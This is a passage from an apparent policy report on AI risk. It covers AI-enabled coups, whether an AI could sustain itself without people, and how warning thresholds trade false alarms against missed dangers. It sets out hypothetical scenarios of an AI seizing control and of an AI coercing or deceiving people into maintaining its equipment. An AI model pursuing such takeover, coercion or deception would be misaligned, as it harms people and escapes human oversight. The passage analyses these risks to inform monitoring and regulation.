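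The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, less than 1% of its workforce. AI could replace all of them and barely change a measure of how much total work it can replace. The important quantity is the share of military, police and government work that AI can do without relying on people who could refuse an order.

AI is far from able to replace an army, which needs drivers, mechanics and people on the ground as well as planners. Courts, rival agencies and other AI companies could also resist a coup. Open models make it harder for one group to keep an ability to itself, but they also help criminals, who used cheap ones in the autumn attacks. These arguments are plausible enough to justify rules about who can give orders to military AI, but they give almost no basis for estimating how likely a coup is.

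### Could AI keep itself running?

An AI that took control and removed people from the economy would need power stations, chip factories, mines and repair crews. Without them, its computers would eventually fail. This is a reason to think the most extreme dangers require very broad automation, including physical work.

Anthropic's study found that the high cost of robots is the main obstacle to automating physical work. Cost may be less of an obstacle to an AI trying to survive, because it wouldn't have to make a profit. A greater obstacle is that robots can do most of their tasks only in limited settings. For example, a robot that can change a part in a tidy laboratory may be unable to repair a flooded substation.

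Such an AI also wouldn't need to do every human job. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. An AI economy would need bottleneck work such as producing electricity and chips, but it could do without supplementary work such as football, kindergartens and most of retail. It might therefore become self-sufficient while people still did a large share of the work in the existing economy.

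AI could do great harm without being self-sufficient. It could get people to maintain its equipment by paying them, threatening them, or deceiving them about whom they were working for, much as dictators depend on the labour of people they control. Self-sufficiency therefore matters mainly for whether AI could do without people altogether. No experiment has tested this, and the supply chains for advanced chips are so complicated that estimates of the automation needed are largely guesswork.

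### False alarms and missed warnings

A threshold used as a warning can give a false alarm or miss a real danger. The table covers both errors for a skill threshold set at expert level and a substitution threshold set at half of the economy's work.

| Danger | Expert-level skill | Half of all work | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can warn before release, but misses cheap attacks of moderate skill | Misses it | Observed attacks; tests on simulated networks |
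| Biological weapons | Can miss help given to novices, or sound when AI knows facts but is little help in practice | Misses it | Tests and expert judgment |
| Runaway AI research | Can warn early, but sounds falsely if returns to research are low | Probably misses it | Acceleration observed; explosion modelled |
| Seizure of power | May sound long before AI can replace soldiers and officials | Can miss it, because few jobs are involved | Argued |
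| Gradual disempowerment | Probably sounds many years early | Closest match, if it counts work AI actually does | Wage effects modelled; loss of control argued |
| AI that can sustain itself | Probably sounds too early | Could sound falsely or too late, depending on which work AI does | Argued |

How many false alarms to accept depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that tightening security unnecessarily costs 1 unit and failing to tighten it in time costs 50. If p is the probability that the danger is real, tightening is worthwhile when

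50 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above about 2%. Now suppose a government is deciding whether to start a large retraining programme, where acting needlessly costs 1 and acting too late costs 2. The programme is worthwhile only if p is above 33%. The same evidence could therefore justify locking down a model without justifying a change in labour policy.

This calculation also leaves out the risk that people who have seen several false alarms will ignore the next one. Measures aimed at a particular danger would probably give fewer false alarms than either general threshold. For runaway research, a regulator could track the share of AI research that AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing that share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. For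 gradual disempowerment, a regulator could track the share of government revenue that comes from wages. Individual income and payroll taxes now provide more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, so a steep decline in that share would show that the government was becoming less dependent on workers.

Companies hold most of the data on automated research, and they have commercial reasons to keep it private, as Anthropic's redactions show. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they improve. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. AISI's experience supports this warning, since only about seven months passed between the first success on its easier network and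 a perfect score on its hardest.
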